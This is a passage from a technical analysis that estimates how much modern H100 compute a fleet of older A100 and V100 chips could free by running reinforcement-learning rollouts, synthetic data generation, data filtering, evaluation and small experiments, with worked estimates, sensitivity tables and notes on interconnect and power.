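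The correction also takes up time on the trainer, which has to process each text once more to calculate the old probabilities. Qi and colleagues put this at about a quarter of the training computation. A program that needed the correction only because it used A100s would therefore lose some of the H100 time that the A100s had freed.

The VeXact study found that capping token ratios while also discarding the worst answers closely tracked the exact baseline. Operators without such a baseline to compare against have to set the thresholds largely by trial and error, and a bad choice might not show up for hundreds of steps.

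### Matching kernels and taking smaller steps

Matching the kernels removes the mismatch at its source. The vLLM and TorchTitan teams' *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates a run with a 1.7-billion-weight model in which vLLM and the training program agreed to the last bit. Lu puts the slowdown at about 2.4 times, and VeXact is also somewhat slower because it fixes the order of its sums. VeXact matched H100s with H100s. Matching an A100 pool with an H100 trainer would require kernels that give identical results on both chips, which no published work seems to have demonstrated. Some non-Nvidia chips do have settings for more consistent rollouts, and vLLM documents them for Huawei's Ascend chips.

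*FP8-RL* (2026) describes a partial remedy for mixture-of-experts models, in which the rollout program records which experts it used and the trainer uses the same ones. This adds to the data the pool sends back, but not prohibitively. DeepSeek-V3 picks 8 experts in each of 58 layers, so the record takes about 464 bytes per token, compared with 8 bytes for the token and its probability. For the same batch, the record totals 30 GB, which takes 12 seconds to send over a 20 Gbps link.

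Smaller updates may also help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Precision*, found that gradient noise and the mismatch rise together during training, and proposed a schedule that shrinks the updates. A later paper with the same main title, *Beyond Precision* (2026), warns that capping and masking can lead to collapse in long runs. Smaller updates would presumably require more of them, and so more rollouts, for the same progress.

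Researchers disagree about whether the mismatch grows during training. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the purely numerical part as roughly constant, while *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) describes abnormal growth in a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. If the mismatch grows, a full run on a pool of older chips could fail even after a short test passes.

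### FP16 instead of BF16

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to BF16, the usual format for training. Apart from one bit for the sign, the two formats divide their 16 bits like this:

| | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for range | 5 | 8 |
| Bits for precision | 10 | 7 |
| Next number after 1 | 1.00098 | 1.0078 |
| Largest number | about 65,500 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |

FP16 has eight times finer steps than BF16, so small differences between kernels are more likely to disappear in rounding. Using it for both training and rollouts made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. On the A100s, training reached almost 100% accuracy with no loss of speed. Qi and colleagues also got better results with FP16 on a dense model with 14 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion.

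The disadvantage of FP16 is its narrow range. Very small gradients round to zero, so the trainer has to multiply them by a large factor and divide it out later, which standard software does automatically. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that extremely large models may exceed the upper limit, and their tests do not reach that size. They also tried FP32 rollouts with a BF16 trainer, which was stable, but generating the rollouts took nearly three times as long.

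The V100's matrix units support FP16 but not BF16. This may be an advantage in reinforcement learning if the H100 trainer also uses FP16, though it looked like a handicap in the comparison of chips. The gain would probably be smaller with a BF16 trainer. Qi and colleagues found that more precise rollouts kept BF16 training stable for longer, but that using FP16 for both rollouts and training worked best. No one appears to have published a test of this on V100s. Their older software and the need to split models over more chips would still cause mismatch.

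Eight-bit rollouts are harder for A100 operators because the INT8 weights that keep an A100 fast are rounded differently from the trainer's weights. *QaRL* (2026) treats the resulting mismatch as a problem to correct during training, so INT8 may bring back the drawbacks of capping and masking.

### What this does to the value of an older pool

An 80 GB A100 can do at most about 0.61 of an H100's work on rollouts. The remedies reduce this by very different amounts if only the A100s need them:

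| Remedy on the A100s | Rollout output, as a share of an H100's |
|---|---|
| FP16 for rollouts and training | 0.61 |
| Discarding 30% of attempts | 0.43 |
| Matched kernels, 2.4 times slower | 0.25 |
| FP32 rollouts, 3 times slower | 0.20 |

The 30% is a pessimistic case, since Li, Liu and colleagues recommend keeping acceptance above 70%. The loss from capping ratios is harder to see because the trainer keeps every attempt but learns less from some of them. *Training inference mismatch*, part of the documentation for the Swift training toolkit, measures this loss with the effective sample size, which is one divided by the average of (*w* ÷ average *w*)², where *w* is an attempt's weight. If half the attempts have a weight of 0.5 and half have 1.5, the effective sample size is 0.8, so 100 attempts are about as useful as 80 equally weighted ones.

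An all-H100 program would also need some of these remedies, so the analyst should subtract only the extra loss on the A100s. That loss could be close to zero for a program that uses FP16 throughout, but more than half the pool's value for one that has to match kernels across two chip generations.

For A100s, the mismatch therefore adds an uncertain amount of overhead and a risk of failed runs. It does not rule them out, since Qi and colleagues trained stably on A100s alone. The risk is greatest for large mixture-of-experts models, which a frontier program would probably want to train. Lu describes work on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, where two common ways of obtaining the old probabilities failed after 60 to 80 steps. Averaging eight recalculations by the inference program kept training stable, but the rollout pool would have to do that extra work.

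For V100s, the evidence supports only a guess. They support the number format needed for the easiest remedy, and their slow speed and small memory probably limit them more than rounding does. An analyst could reasonably value A100 rollouts at somewhat less than the chips' speed alone would suggest, and discount V100 rollouts more until someone tests them.

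## Synthetic data, data filtering and evaluation on older chips

Rollouts are awkward for old chips because training has to wait for them and their probabilities need to match the trainer's. Synthetic data, data filtering and evaluation mostly avoid both problems, and their results are small enough to send over an ordinary internet connection. Old chips still differ from new ones in speed and memory, and some of these jobs depend much more on a chip's arithmetic speed than rollouts do.

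### How a model writes training text

Developers have turned to synthetic data because good web text is running short. *BeyondWeb* (2025) calls this shortage a "data wall" and describes the most common response, source rephrasing. A model is instructed to rewrite a web page, and the new version goes into the training data.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested many instructions for rewriting web pages with a model. Four of them asked the model to turn a page into a math problem with a solution, a list of questions and answers, a table, or a tutorial. For each version, they trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. All four formats gave higher average benchmark scores (14.3 to 15.3) than a well-filtered web corpus (13.8).

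Rewriting involves a lot of reading. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the average source document had 1,243 tokens and the average rewrite had 708. The table applies the two speed limits from earlier sections to a document and rewrite of these lengths. It uses the example model with 32 billion weights and assumes that chips do arithmetic at half their peak speed.

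| Seconds of one chip's time per document | V100 (32 GB) | A100 (80 GB) | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 1,243 tokens | 1.27 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Writing 708 tokens | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Total | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Speed, as a share of an H100 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 1 |

The A100 runs at only 0.39 of an H100's speed on these texts, compared with 0.61 on long rollouts. The texts are so short that about 230 fit on a pair of A100s at once, and at that batch size arithmetic speed limits generation as well as prompt processing.

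Producing worked solutions consists mostly of generating tokens, so it suits older chips better. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how DeepSeek made about 600,000 reasoning examples for its R1 model. A partly trained version of the model wrote several answers to each question, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. Fixed rules could check some answers, and DeepSeek-V3 compared others with a reference solution. The math examples average 6,094 tokens. At that length, memory bandwidth limits generation speed, and an A100 should run at about 0.6 times the speed of an H100.

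### Batches that can wait

A rewritten web page is as useful in three months as it is today, so synthetic data jobs can run whenever chips are free. *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) describes a collection of chatbot responses that took about 10,000 H100-hours to generate, spread over two months on a shared cluster of 96 H100s, or about 7% of the cluster's capacity over that period.

The project never used more than one eight-chip server for a model, so it needed no fast links between servers. For each model, the operators used as few chips as possible and then made the context window as large as the remaining memory allowed. They ran the largest models in FP8, so anyone using A100s would have to convert the weights first.

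Synthetic data is easy to send over a network. FinePhrase, the dataset that Niklaus and colleagues built from their findings, has 486 billion tokens. At four bytes per token, it takes up 1.9 TB, which a 1 Gbps link can transfer in a little over four hours.

### How strong the writing model must be

Evidence is mixed on whether good synthetic data requires a model too large for older chips, and it varies with the kind of text. If such a large model is needed, older chips would be of little use for generating the data.

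For rewriting, small models seem to be enough. Niklaus and colleagues wrote the synthetic data with versions of Google's Gemma 3 ranging from 270 million to 27 billion weights. The smallest was clearly too weak, but quality stopped improving consistently above about 1 billion weights. This held when they trained models of up to 6.2 billion weights on the data. A more complicated instruction, to plan before rewriting, worked better with the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma. Researchers on an earlier project, REWIRE, had claimed that rewriting needs a large model. The Gemma tests covered short training runs and English benchmarks, so they can't establish what a frontier model needs.

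Writing difficult training data requires more capable models. The model that wrote DeepSeek's reasoning examples was about as large as DeepSeek-V3, which needs two A100 servers. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft wrote the data for phi-4 with GPT-4o, a stronger model than phi-4. Moonshot used models to create entire practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and grading rules.

One way around the size problem is to use a strong model briefly and a small one for most of the writing. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias, describes SYNTH, a dataset made this way. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 133 million tokens of examples, and Pleias used them to train smaller models that wrote almost 80 billion tokens, about 600 times as many. The model that wrote the questions was a version of Gemma with 12 billion weights. It takes 24 GB in a 16-bit format, so it fits on one 32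 GB V100 with a little room for texts. A program would need a strong model only for the first step and could use a commercial one.

Mid-sized models fit on old servers too. *CasualSynth* (2026) reports running models of 70 billion weights in FP16 on four 80 GB H100s, and models of 8 billion weights on one. Four 80 GB A100s have the same memory. A server of eight 32 GB V100s could hold the larger model's 140 GB of weights with 116 GB left for caches, and V100s run FP16 at full speed. On the H100s, the larger model produced 12.4 records a minute and the smaller one 38.7. If each figure is for a single copy of the model, the smaller model produced about 12 times as many records per chip.

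*Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) describes running a 70-billion-weight model on two Nvidia A6000s, workstation cards from the A100's generation. The cards have 96 GB of memory between them, so the weights must have been stored at about 8 bits each or fewer.

### Three public datasets and a conversion to A100-hours

Most projects that publish their costs used H100s:

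- FinePhrase took about 14,700 H100-hours. The writing model had 1.7 billion weights.
- The final SYNTH corpus took 6,145 H100-hours. All the computing for the project, including development, came to 16,044 H100-hours, of which 10,804 went to generating text.
- *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) puts the cost of rewriting 20.8 million documents at 23,703 H100-hours, with the model spread over four chips.

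The number of tokens generated per H100-hour varies widely between projects. Based on project totals, it was about 33 million for FinePhrase, 13 million for SYNTH and 1.6 million for the math and code rewriting. Niklaus and colleagues put it at about 1.1 million for REWIRE, which generated text with a 70-billion-parameter model, but warn that such comparisons rely on reported figures.

The math and code project is the easiest to convert because it gives the average lengths and speeds. Each document had 836 tokens and each rewrite had 1,819. Four H100s together read about 2,000 tokens a second and wrote about 3,000, so one document took

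836 ÷ 2,000 + 1,819 ÷ 3,000 = 0.42 + 0.61 = 1.02 seconds

of a four-chip group's time. Reading accounts for 41% of that. With the earlier ratios of 3.2 A100-hours per H100-hour for reading and 1.6 for writing, the job converts as follows:

| | H100-hours | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 9,700 | 31,000 |
| Writing | 14,000 | 23,000 |
| Total | 23,700 | 54,000 |

The A100 therefore does about 0.44 of an H100's work on this job. If arithmetic also limited the writing, the total would rise to about 75,000 A100-hours. The H100s in this project had 94 GB each, so 80 GB A100s would hold fewer texts at once and might do somewhat worse. The original figure is an estimate, and it treats reading and writing as separate steps, although inference programs usually overlap them.

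The job takes 54,000 A100-hours, so 5,000 A100s would finish it in 11 hours. Frontier developers work at a much larger scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, drawn from a 20-trillion-token mix. For that mix, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, most of them rewritten web pages. Generating 8 trillion tokens would take about 240,000 H100-hours at FinePhrase's rate and about 7.3 million at REWIRE's. Counting an A100 as 0.39 of an H100, the same 5,000 A100s would need about five days at FinePhrase's rate and five months at REWIRE's.

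That range comes almost entirely from the size of the writing model and the complexity of the instruction. The writing model's size is probably the most useful single fact for an analyst to learn about a synthetic data program.

Measured speeds on A100s can also mislead, because a low speed may reflect how operators use the chips. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) describes generating imaginary conversations between therapists and clients on four 80 GB A100s. Each of seven models took about 4.5 days, or roughly 430 A100-hours, to write 2,090 conversations. A typical conversation took three minutes, which comes to 4.4 days for all 2,090, so the system seems to have written them one at a time. Writing dozens at once would have been many times faster.

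Synthetic data also takes a larger share of compute in small projects than it would in large ones. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), the data pipeline took 26.7% of the H100-hours for a model with 400 million weights, but 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion. For one SYNTH model with 600 million weights, generation took 65% of the H100-hours, even after Pleias divided the compute for the corpus among four models. The compute needed to write a corpus doesn't depend on the size of the model that will train on it, but the compute needed for pretraining does. The same corpus would therefore take a much smaller share of a frontier program's compute, so these percentages need adjusting before they are used to estimate the movable share.

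### Filtering with classifiers

A classifier model reads a document and returns a score. It generates no text, so almost all its work is prefill, where an A100 does only 32% of an H100's work and a V100 only 13%.

The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web corpus, scores documents from 0 to 5 for educational value. It was trained on ratings by a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The classifier reads only 512 tokens at a time, so when Pleias used it to check its synthetic dataset SYNTH, it averaged the scores of up to four 512-token windows per document. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, a model scored 11.8 after training on documents rated 4 or 5, and 8.8 after training on documents rated 0 or 1.

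The poor ratio matters less than it seems to, because small classifiers need so little computing. Olmo 3's developers started with a pool of about 9 trillion tokens. At 1,243 tokens per document, that is about 7.2 billion documents. The table estimates the time to score them all on chips running at half their peak speed:

| Model | What it reads | V100-hours | A100-hours | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
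| 100 million weights | First 512 tokens of each document | 3,300 | 1,300 | 420 |
| 1 billion weights | Everything | 80,000 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 32 billion weights | Everything | 2.6 million | 1 million | 320,000 |

These are lower limits, since chips running small models often spend much of their time waiting for the next batch of data. Even if the real figure for the smallest model were ten times higher, 1,000 V100s would finish in about a day and a half. Filtering may be the best job for V100s, because the model takes only 0.2 GB of their small memory and the work can be done months before the main run starts. However, moving filtering to old chips would free only a few hundred to a few thousand H100-hours.

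Filtering with a large model takes far more compute, and only part of it is prefill. The math and code project also had a language model score the same 20.8 million documents. It read 836 tokens and wrote 1,271 per document, presumably because it explained its rating. This took 19,477 H100-hours, about half of them for reading. By the same conversion, A100s would need about 47,000 hours, so an A100 does about 0.42 times as much work per hour as an H100.

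Those 20.8 million documents are about 0.3% of the number in the table, so scoring a whole web corpus this way would take hundreds of times as much compute. More likely, a large model would rate a sample, and a classifier trained on those ratings would score the rest.

"Data filtering" in a declaration could therefore mean a few thousand chip-hours or several million. The analyst can tell which from the size of the scoring model, the number of documents and whether the model generates text.

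### Evaluation

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use to run benchmarks, and the available figures are small. Pleias, whose models were tiny by frontier standards, used 71 of its 16,044 H100-hours (0.4%) for evaluation, although its final comparison covered 30 benchmarks. A full round of scoring and analysis for *DEBATE* (2025), a benchmark for simulated discussions between AI agents, usually takes less than one hour on an H100. Simulating the discussions takes another 4 to 12 hours for each openly available model.

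Reasoning models take more compute to test because their answers are long and developers sample many per question. DeepSeek sampled 64 R1 answers per question on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It sampled 16 per question on MATH and 8 on a coding benchmark. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and the reported score is the average success rate over all the answers.

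Such a test requires 22,592 answers, with many answers per problem, to cover the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 198 in the hardest GPQA set and the 500 in the usual MATH subset. At 8,000 tokens per answer, the example model with 32 billion weights would generate 181 million tokens, which takes about 87 A100-hours or 53 H100-hours at the speeds from earlier sections. Repeating the test every day of Olmo 3's six-week pretraining run would take less than 4,000 A100-hours, while the run itself took almost a million H100-hours.

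Agent tests take more compute. If 500 tasks each ran to 128,000 tokens, the same model would need about 425 A100-hours or 258 H100-hours. The A100 would probably do somewhat worse than these estimates, because the model also reads its tools' output. A developer that tests many versions of a model on many agent benchmarks could still use a substantial number of chips.

In one common kind of multiple-choice test, the model writes nothing, and the program compares the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer. Grading can involve a lot of reading. To check SYNTH models for false claims, Pleias had DeepSeek-V3 split each answer into individual facts and compare them with a Wikipedia article. A grader as large as DeepSeek-V3 can need far more memory than the model under test.

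Older chips take longer to return results. A fully loaded pair of A100s takes about 21 minutes to generate an answer of 32,768 tokens, compared with 13 on H100s, and adding chips does not speed up a single answer. This delay is harmless in a daily test but inconvenient when researchers need a result before deciding what to do next. It can also lower scores on tasks with time limits, because the model generates fewer tokens before time runs out.

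Scores may also differ slightly from those on the chips that will run the finished model, but Qi and colleagues measured differences of less than one percentage point between number formats, which is small compared with the noise in most benchmarks. If a model answers 60% of 500 questions correctly, with one attempt at each, the standard error is about 2.2 points. The gap may be larger if the A100s run an INT8 version and the finished product uses FP8, because the two versions have different weights. A developer can repeat the final tests on the deployment chips using a few dozen chip-hours, so these differences are a weak reason to keep all evaluation on modern hardware.

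### Small experiments and what DeepSeek did with its A100s

Small experiments are not supporting jobs in the strict sense, but old chips can still take them off the modern ones.

The best-known case is DeepSeek's. The appendix of the R1 paper, a version of which *Nature* published in September 2025, says that the company used A100s "to prepare for the experiments with a smaller model (30B parameters)". The good results gave it the confidence to move on to the full-size models, R1-Zero and R1, which have 660 billion weights. It trained those on 512 H800s:

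| Work | H800-hours |
|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero, about 198 hours | 101,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 |
| Training R1, about 80 hours | 41,000 |
| Total | 147,000 |

The paper doesn't say how many A100s were used, how long they ran, or whether they generated rollouts, updated weights or both. It lists the creation of fine-tuning data under H800s. The case is good evidence that a leading developer found A100s useful for preparation at a scale of 30 billion weights, but no evidence that DeepSeek moved rollouts or synthetic data generation for the full-size model to old chips.

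The data creation produced about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, some of them reused from DeepSeek-V3. It took 5,000 H800-hours, mostly spent generating text. Li and colleagues list the H800 with the same memory bandwidth as the H100. Based on memory bandwidth, the same work would take about 8,200 A100-hours, if the A100 servers have fast enough links to run such a large model together.

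Researchers outside the large companies still use A100s for experiments. *Which Geometry on Which Layer?*, a study of training methods published in October 2026, used about 2,400 A100-hours and 100 H100-hours, with never more than four A100s in use at once. Its largest models had 1 billion weights and took about 140 hours each on a single A100. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* reports running 1,800 training configurations in 900 hours, or half an hour each.

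In small training runs, the A100 performs better relative to the H100 than its arithmetic speed implies. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) found that machines with eight A100s or four H100s both took eight to nine days to train a model with 1 billion weights. One A100 was therefore worth about half an H100, while the specifications imply 0.32. The comparison covers one model on whole machines, so a range of 0.3 to 0.5 is safer than either figure.

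The main drawback of running experiments on old chips is the wait. Niklaus and colleagues trained each of their test models on 64 H100s. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a run with 1.2 billion weights and 21 billion tokens needs about 1.5 × 10^20 operations. At 25% of peak speed, that takes 64 H100s about 2.7 hours and one server of eight A100s about 67 hours. A researcher using the A100 server would therefore get one result in about three days instead of several a day.

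However, 5,000 A100s make up 625 such servers, which could run 625 of these experiments at once. This suits parallel work, such as comparing dozens of ways to filter data, much better than work in which each experiment depends on the last. Some comparisons also have to stay on one kind of chip. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) analyzes its A100 and H100 runs separately because identical settings on different chips do not guarantee identical training runs.

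Experiments could be the largest workload that old chips take over, since they probably use more of a developer's computing than filtering and evaluation combined. Pleias, for instance, used 62% of its H100-hours for exploratory work. But analysts have little basis for estimating how many of a frontier developer's experiments would fit on one old server.

### Ratings for the four jobs

The last column gives the A100's output as a share of an H100's. Except for small experiments, these shares are based on the chips' specifications, and real performance may be lower.

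| Job | Dependence on memory bandwidth | Dependence on arithmetic | Model size | Acceptable delay | A100's share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | High for worked solutions, moderate for rewriting | Low for worked solutions, high for rewriting | From 1 billion weights for rewriting to hundreds of billions for hard problems | Weeks or months | About 0.6 for worked solutions, 0.4 for rewriting |
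| Data filtering | Low for classifiers, moderate for written ratings | High | Under 1 billion weights for most classifiers, far more for written ratings | Weeks or months | About 0.3 for classifiers, 0.4 for written ratings |
| Evaluation | High for long answers | High for multiple choice and grading | Same as the model under test, plus any grader | Hours or days | About 0.6 for long answers, 0.3 for multiple choice |
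| Small experiments | Moderate | High | Up to a few billion weights on one server | Hours or days | 0.3 to 0.5 |

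## Worked estimate of the modern compute an older fleet frees

The analyst now has a rough range for how much of a program's work could move, how fast old chips would do it, and how much of their output the program could use. One formula combines them:

freed chips = min(*M*, *N* × *s* × *u* × *q*)

- *M* is the number of modern chips now doing work that older chips could take over.
- *N* is the number of old chips.
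- *s* is their relative speed, an old chip's output on that work as a share of a modern chip's.
- *u* is their utilization, the share of the time that they are working.
- *q* is the usable share of their output, after the program discards stale, late or mismatched rollouts.

The product *N* × *s* × *u* × *q* is the fleet's capacity, measured in modern chips. The formula takes the smaller number because a fleet can't free more modern chips than it can replace, and it can't free chips that are doing other work.

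Utilization and the usable share should count only the losses that the old chips add. For example, *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that in synchronous training, the chip that finished first sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase, but H100s lose time this way too. If H100s in a rollout pool work 80% of the time and the A100s that replace them do too, *u* is 1, not 0.8.

### A program with 10,000 H100s

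Suppose a state has 10,000 H100s, with 4,000 on the main run, 4,000 on generation (rollouts, synthetic data, filtering and evaluation) and 2,000 on experiments. All the inputs are illustrative round numbers. The 40% share for generation is somewhat above the middle estimate of 31% for movable work.

The state also owns 10,000 A100s. At a relative speed of 0.5 and a utilization of 0.8, with all their output usable, they do the work of 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4,000 H100s. This is exactly the number on generation, so all 4,000 can join the main run and double it. The table shows how the result changes with a different fleet or a different program:

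| Case | Movable H100s | Fleet's capacity, in H100s | Freed H100s | Growth of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
| 20,000 A100s | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
| 10,000 V100s, relative speed 0.15 | 4,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 30% |
| 10,000 A100s, generation only 10% of the program | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25% |
| 10,000 A100s, half their output usable | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% |

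A fleet of 20,000 A100s frees no more H100s from generation than a fleet of 10,000, because only 4,000 H100s are doing that work. The extra A100s could take over some experiments. If half the experiments fit on single A100 servers and each A100 runs them at 0.4 times the speed of an H100, about 3,100 more A100s would free another 1,000 H100s.

The doubling exceeds the limit of 1 ÷ (1 − movable share) given earlier, which would be 1.67 here, because all the freed chips in this example go to the main run. The limit assumes they are spread over all training, including experiments.

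A relative speed of 0.5 is plausible for a mixture of jobs. The next table divides the 4,000 generation chips among three kinds of work, with the A100 speeds estimated earlier for each:

| Work | H100s now | A100's relative speed | A100s needed at 0.8 utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long rollouts and worked solutions | 2,500 | 0.6 | 5,200 |
| Rewriting web pages and written ratings | 1,000 | 0.4 | 3,100 |
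| Classifiers and multiple-choice tests | 500 | 0.3 | 2,100 |
| Total | 4,000 | 0.48 on average | 10,400 |

A smaller fleet would free the most H100s by generating long rollouts first. For example, 5,000 A100s free 2,400 H100s if they all generate long rollouts, but only about 1,900 if they take an equal share of every job. If the program has to discard more than a third of the A100s' rollouts, rewriting web pages would free more H100s.

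### A year with 128 second-hand V100s

The relative speeds can be checked against *DumpsterCluster* (2026), in which Cao, Guo and colleagues built a cluster of 128 V100s entirely from used parts, ran it for a year, and compared its speed with that of newer chips on two Llama models.

| Model | Chip | Tokens per second, per chip | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | H100 | 29,343 | 1 |
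| | A100 (80 GB) | 12,451 | 0.42 |
| | V100 (16 GB) | 1,750 | 0.06 |
| 70 billion weights | H100 | 2,486 | 1 |
| | A100 (80 GB) | 1,080 | 0.43 |
| | V100 (16 GB) | 12 | 0.005 |

The A100 result of 0.42 is close to the 0.5 in the example. At that value, 10,000 A100s would free about 3,400 H100s and enlarge the main run by 84%. The V100 results are far below 0.15. With the smaller model, 10,000 V100s would free 480 H100s and enlarge the main run by 12%. With the larger model, they would free about 40 H100s and enlarge it by 1%.

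It is hard to know how far to trust the V100 figures. The V100s had 16 GB of memory, and the 32 GB version would do better on the larger model, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. The V100s also ran software that Cao and colleagues wrote themselves, while the A100s and H100s ran vLLM. The tables are labelled "prefill-heavy", but the text describes 100-token prompts with 1,024-token answers, which is mostly decode. The figures for all 128 V100s are exact multiples of those for smaller groups, so they are probably extrapolations. Even so, 0.15 looks generous for V100s with 16 GB.

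The year of operation is better evidence on reliability. The cluster had 58 incidents, and resets fixed 50 of them. The other eight needed new parts: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one V100. Cao and colleagues recommend keeping 10% more chips than the work requires. If a fleet holds 10% of its chips in reserve and the rest spend 10% of their time waiting, its utilization is 0.81, close to the 0.8 in the example.

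Time that the trainer and the rollout pool spend waiting for each other may waste more compute than breakdowns do, and tests can fail to show it. Li and colleagues, for instance, gave their trainer spare capacity so that it never held up the rollouts, which a program trying to get the most from its H100s would not want to do.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time. In every row, the main run starts with 4,000 H100s, and experiments use whatever generation does not.

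| Input | Range for A100s | Growth of the main run with 10,000 A100s | Range for V100s | Growth of the main run with 10,000 V100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movable share of the program | 4% to 60% | 10% to 100% | 4% to 60% | 10% to 30% |
| Relative speed | 0.3 to 0.6 | 60% to 100% | 0.005 to 0.27 | 1% to 54% |
| Utilization | 0.5 to 0.9 | 63% to 100% | 0.5 to 0.9 | 19% to 34% |
| Usable share | 0.4 to 1 | 40% to 100% | 0.4 to 1 | 12% to 30% |

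The A100 estimate depends most on the movable share, which changes the result tenfold and has the weakest evidence of any input. The V100 estimate depends most on relative speed, because V100s are too slow to take over all the generation work.

The analyst should therefore roughly estimate both numbers in the formula before refining either. If the fleet's capacity is already well above the number of movable H100s, better measurements of old chips won't change the answer. In the example, the two numbers are equal for a fleet of 10,000 A100s or about 33,000 V100s. If generation took only 1,000 H100s, 2,500 A100s would be enough to free them all.

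Better data on the share of reinforcement-learning time spent on rollouts would narrow the estimate of the movable share only modestly. New measurements are mostly high: *RollPacker* (2025) reports 71% in one task, *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports 70–80%, and *History Rhymes* reports 84–91%, rising above 95% when answers could reach 32,000 tokens or more. But using 95% in the middle estimate raises the movable share only from 31% to 38%. The shares of compute that go to reinforcement learning and synthetic data are still larger sources of uncertainty.

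### Comparison with a plain arithmetic count

The usual way to estimate how many modern chips an old fleet equals is to compare peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) does this for the world's AI companies and warns that actual performance may vary. By this measure, 10,000 A100s are 10,000 × 312 ÷ 989, or about 3,150 H100-equivalents.

If the state had 3,150 extra H100s instead of its A100s and used them all for the main run, the run would grow by 79%. In the worked example, the A100s let it grow by 100%. The arithmetic count, which leaves out memory bandwidth, therefore understates the fleet's contribution by about a fifth, even though the example already subtracts 20% for utilization.

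The error is larger for some other chips. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, a policy paper from an American think tank, estimates that Nvidia's H20 is about 20% faster than the H100 at inference, although it is slow at training. IFP proposes adding memory bandwidth to the measures that American export controls use. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), counts memory size as well as computing capacity, and an 80 GB A100 has as much memory as an H100.

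The arithmetic count of 3,150 H100s can also be too high. If generation takes only a tenth of the program's compute, the A100s free 1,000 H100s. If half their rollouts are unusable, they free 2,000. If they only run classifiers, they free about 2,500 after utilization losses, provided there is that much classification to do.

For 10,000 V100s, the arithmetic count is about 1,260, which happens to be close to the 1,200 in the worked example. At the speeds Cao and colleagues measured, however, the arithmetic count would be 2.6 times too high for the small model and more than 30 times too high for the large one.

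### Whether the freed H100s can join the main run

All these figures assume that the 4,000 generation chips are in the same cluster as the 4,000 training chips, or have a link to it that can carry gradients.

For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 trained on 8,000 H100s, a rough calculation suggests that link would need to carry about 30 terabits a second to keep the gradient exchange to 5% of the computing time. The gradient takes about 1.3 TB in a 16-bit format. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that DeepSeek trained the model on batches of up to 63 million tokens. The H100s, running at 25% of peak speed, would need about 7 seconds for such a batch, at six operations per token for each of the 37 billion weights the model uses. Exchanging the gradient at 20 gigabits a second, which is enough for sending new weights to a rollout pool, would take 9 minutes.

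Such links exist. In the same article, Epoch AI plans a network of 23 sites in which each pair of optical fibers carries about 51 terabits a second, and estimates that laying fiber underground costs about $53,000 a kilometer. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training across two sites 1,000 km apart on a model with 340 billion weights. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, according to *Multicluster training*. Using a distant rollout pool therefore delays a program that must first build the link, but a state could probably build it.

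Some training methods need far less bandwidth. In DiLoCo, developed at Google, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and the sites then combine the changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which no site waits for the others. It weights each site's changes by how much text the site has processed, so slow sites can contribute without distorting the result. Google DeepMind reports performance comparable to ordinary training, but it tested the method on the order of a thousand real chips and simulated larger numbers. The lack of a fast link between two sites is therefore only moderate evidence that they can't work on one model.

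This method could also let A100s join the main run as a slow site. Training depends mostly on arithmetic speed, so the plain count would apply, and 10,000 A100s would add at most the work of about 3,150 H100s. Using the A100s to take over generation is worth more to the program as long as it has 4,000 H100s to free.

### Power

A freed H100 keeps its own power supply, but the old chips that replace it need a new one. At the power draws given earlier, and with the example's relative speeds and utilization, the cost in power is:

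| Chip doing the generation | Watts per H100's worth of work |
|---|---|
| H100 | 600 |
| A100 | 1,000 |
| V100 | 2,500 |

If the state has no spare power, it would have to turn off about 1.7 H100s for every H100 that the A100s replace, which would reduce the program's total compute. Ten thousand A100s would draw about 4 megawatts, or 8 with servers and cooling. Epoch AI argues that it is easier to find smaller amounts of power at several sites than a large amount at one. The state would therefore more plausibly run the old chips at a separate site with its own power and leave the freed H100s where they are.

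### Timing, data and staff

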